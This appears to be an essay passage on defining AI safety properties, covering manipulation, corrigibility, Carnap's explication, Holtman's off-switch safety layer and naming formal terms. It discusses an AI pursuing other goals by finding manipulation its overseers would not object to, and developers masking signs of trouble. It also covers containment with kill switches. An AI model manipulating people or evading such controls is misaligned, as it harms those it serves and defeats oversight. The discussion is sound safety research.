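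Instead of defining manipulation, you could tell an AI not to do anything you would consider manipulative and to ask you about borderline cases, as one reader proposed. Another reader replied that an AI with some other goal would look for methods you wouldn't object to at the time, even if you would object now to a description of the whole process. The first reader answered that an AI that really wanted to follow the instruction would use all its intelligence to avoid such methods. But then you would be relying on the AI's motives rather than on a definition.

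Wentworth replied that a True Name probably exists, though he admitted that his argument doesn't help anyone find it. He argued that a general intelligence solves problems by splitting them into smaller ones, and that if the part working on one subproblem could take over the others, the whole system would keep losing track of its goals. Any very capable mind would therefore need a way for its parts to cooperate without manipulating each other, and there may be one natural way to do this.

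Byrnes doubted that minds have such separate parts. He argued that someone drying a sweater to wear tonight won't shrink it in a hot dryer, because they remember throughout that they want to look nice. Wentworth pointed out that people often do get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Even if Wentworth is right, the parts of a mind serve a goal that the whole already has. People are often still working out what they want, so a rule that protects a settled goal may not cover how an AI should treat them.

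### Starting from the informal idea

Harms thinks finding a simple, natural concept of corrigibility that people can point to is more important than writing down a precise measure and training an AI on it. A formula is hard to get exactly right, and it can keep people from noticing better concepts nearby. He still finds mathematics useful for exposing problems. People with only an intuitive idea of corrigibility can easily imagine that a corrigible AI will behave like a helpful human servant, and small worked examples can show where it wouldn't.

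In 2025, while working through a toy problem, Harms discovered that his own formula rewarded an AI for ruining the universe. Other researchers had read the formula without noticing this. Harms now keeps it only as a warning, but he still considers corrigibility a promising target.

If you start from an informal idea, it is hard to know when you have achieved it. Harms now takes this problem more seriously, and explains it with the example of an engine that makes a grinding noise. If you take the engine apart and replace some pieces, the noise may stop even though the fault remains. You can check by driving the car, but testing a very powerful AI could cause a catastrophe. He now expects that, without a good theory of how minds work, developers will keep removing signs of trouble until the system looks safe, whether or not it is.

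### How far may a definition depart from the word?

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for turning an "inexact, prescientific concept" into a new, exact one (quoted in De Benedetto 2023). The two concepts don't have to match perfectly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, the new concept should be similar to the old one, but more exact and more fruitful for theory. If several candidates do equally well, we should choose the simplest.

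Brun (2016) mentions mineralogists, who use the Mohs scale, on which one mineral is harder than another if it can scratch the other. In everyday speech, "hard" also suggests that something is difficult to break, but a hammer can shatter diamond, which is at the top of the scale. This difference doesn't mislead mineralogists, because they know what the scale measures.

Several of the safety definitions do well by Carnap's standards. "Uninfluenceable" is exact, and it has led to useful theorems about how learning can go wrong, so its differences from the everyday word are no reason to reject it as theory. Byrnes similarly thinks, in his comments, that a muddled everyday concept can have a well-defined concept close to it, and that it is pointless to argue about whether the everyday concept was "really" the well-defined one all along.

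Brun describes explication as re-engineering concepts for theoretical purposes, and contrasts it with making them more exact for purely practical reasons. A safety guarantee has a practical purpose, and many of the people who rely on it will know only the everyday meaning of "safe". They can misread the guarantee in the same way that someone told diamond is the hardest mineral might expect it to survive a hammer blow, when "hardest" means most resistant to scratching.

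For these people, it matters whether a definition is too strict or too loose. A definition that is too strict can still support a guarantee, as long as everything that meets it has the intended effect. Harms's stopgap is too strict because it penalises good influence on people's values as well as bad. If an AI could follow it perfectly, the stopgap would protect people's values from manipulation without anyone having to define manipulation, but the AI would be less useful. A definition that is too loose is much more dangerous, even if it fails only in one rare case, because strong optimisation may find that case. So even if Byrnes is right that manipulation has no faithful definition, it might still be possible to guarantee that a system doesn't manipulate people.

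Carnap also thought that some psychological concepts might have no good numerical version, and that researchers should then look for useful comparisons or categories. People might agree that one reply is more manipulative than another without agreeing on a score for either. Such comparisons would be enough to choose the better of two systems, but not to guarantee that the better one is acceptable.

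### Guarantees for a whole system

To guarantee that an AI system will do no harm, we need a model of the world as well as a definition of harm. In the discussion of the radio leak, one reader distinguished two ways a secure design can fail. Engineers might overlook a way to exploit a signal they know about. A proof of zero mutual information would rule this out. Or they might miss a signal entirely, such as the device's vibrations, which the proof wouldn't cover. The reader admitted that an attacker could exploit this gap, but still thought the definition helped engineers decide what to investigate.

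In a 2019 paper, Holtman described a safety layer that makes "arbitrarily advanced" agents corrigible, and proved that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". He and Alex Turner disagreed about how much the proof guarantees. Turner read the abstract as a claim about how real systems would behave once deployed. Holtman replied that he had proved six formal properties under stated conditions, and that nobody can guarantee zero risk.

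Turner asked how an agent could distinguish a person pressing its off switch from a rock falling on it. Holtman's agent doesn't try to, and stops in both cases. Holtman didn't trust any learned system to tell people from rocks in every emergency, and an accidental stop would usually be just an inconvenience. This definition, too, is deliberately stricter than the intended effect, which removes a difficult problem from the proof.

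Holtman would handle the remaining risks with ordinary safety engineering. Suppose an AI runs a paperclip factory and its developers have tested it under the conditions there. To preserve those conditions, he would keep the AI inside with physical barriers, overseers willing to use a kill switch, and a design that makes it less likely to want to leave. He would also keep out intruders and radically new technology. Turner doubted that this could work for very advanced AI, because people might not survive the tests. He also asked whether keeping conditions the same would mean pausing the world forever.

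Holtman's approach has the advantage that somebody is responsible for keeping the proof's assumptions true. This is realistic for a factory, where walls and a gate limit who and what can enter. It is much harder for a general assistant that millions of people use in their homes and offices, where nobody controls the conditions.

### What to call the property

Turner also suggested writing POWER for the formal quantity and "power" for the everyday idea. Holtman thought this departed too far from normal mathematical writing, in which authors often use a word in both senses and expect readers to tell which is meant. He added that people who dislike a name will complain whether or not it is in capitals.

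Holtman's experience suggests that readers don't always distinguish between the senses of "corrigibility". When he wrote the 2019 paper, he assumed that people in AI safety would connect the word with the list of requirements that Soares and colleagues had published in 2015. Later that year, he found that people meant very different things by it, and he has since avoided the word as much as possible in his technical papers.

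Capitalizing a term to mark its formal sense helps careful readers, but the capitals are lost in speech, and the title *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* doesn't use them this way. A coined term such as G0034 creates no false expectations, but it is hard to remember, and anyone explaining it to an outsider will probably use an everyday word.

"Legitimate" may be a slightly better everyday word. One of Byrnes's readers prefers to ask whether a change of mind is legitimate, meaning roughly that you would trust the opinions you would have afterwards. Many people refuse heroin because they don't trust the opinions they would have after taking it, even though they expect to enjoy it and want more. The reader thought that a full account of legitimacy would be as complicated as human values. Byrnes agreed that the word was helpful, but didn't consider it a True Name.

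Holtman is probably right that no name will satisfy everyone. But people deciding how closely to watch a system don't need a single word for its properties. They can use a description such as "it stops if anything presses the button, even a rock", which is longer than "corrigible" but much harder to misunderstand.
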